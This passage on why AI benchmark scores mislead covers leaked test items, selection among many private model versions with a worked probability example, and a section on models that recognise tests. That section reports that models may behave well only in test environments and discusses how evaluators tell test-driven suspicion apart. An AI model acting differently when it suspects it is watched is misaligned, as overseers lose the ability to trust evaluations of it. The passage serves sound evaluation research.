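Even a drop in score on new items can mislead, because the new items may be harder, as they were for ImageNet. Comparing models helps, because a model that was exposed to the old questions should lose more on new ones than a model that wasn't.

These causes can also combine. A developer might train 20 models on different mixtures of practice questions, one of which happens to include a few leaked test items, and keep the highest scorer. Selection would then favour that mixture, even if the developer didn't know about the leak.

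### Models that suspect a test

Models can also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. Repeated testing could teach them to do so, since developers discard models that fail and keep those that pass, but they could also learn to detect tests in other ways.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on work at Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between cases where the task makes a model suspect a test and cases where the test environment does. A model that knows how people currently use AI could reasonably suspect a test the first time someone put it in charge of a very high-stakes task, even if no one had selected models on similar tests. It would probably be just as suspicious if real users gave it the same task, so the test could still predict its behaviour. Suspicion caused by the environment is a bigger problem, because the model might then behave well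 only in the test. The case study uses tasks from real deployments to tell the two apart.

GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, as noted earlier. Selection could have caused this, but so could greater general ability or training text that describes AI evaluations. If the candidates that passed a test were more suspicious than those that failed, this would show that the test favours suspicious models, but not how they became suspicious. To find out whether test feedback teaches suspicion, developers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without that feedback and compare them on tests that neither model had influenced.

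### When nobody knows the number of attempts

Suppose a developer's new model scores 25 points higher on a leaderboard than its last one. The old model's true score is well established, and the noise in the new score has a standard deviation of 11 points. If the new model is no better than the old one, a single attempt would score at least 25 points higher about 1% of the time. If the developer privately tested 27 equally good versions and published only the best score, that score would be this high 27% of the time. With 100 versions, it would be this high 69% of the time. An outsider who sees only the published score can't tell which of these figures applies.

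Knowing how many versions a developer tested would not be enough to explain a score, because it also matters whether the developer used the results of some versions to build others. Fresh votes or fresh items would show how much of the score was luck, but not how much of the rest came from learning patterns specific to the test.

Roelofs and colleagues could study overfitting on Kaggle because the site records both scores for every submission. Singh and colleagues had to infer the number of private models from battles they collected on Chatbot Arena. Their count of 27 for Meta covers only the main leaderboard, and another 16 on the image leaderboard bring the total to 43. Tests that a developer runs on its own computers leave no public record.
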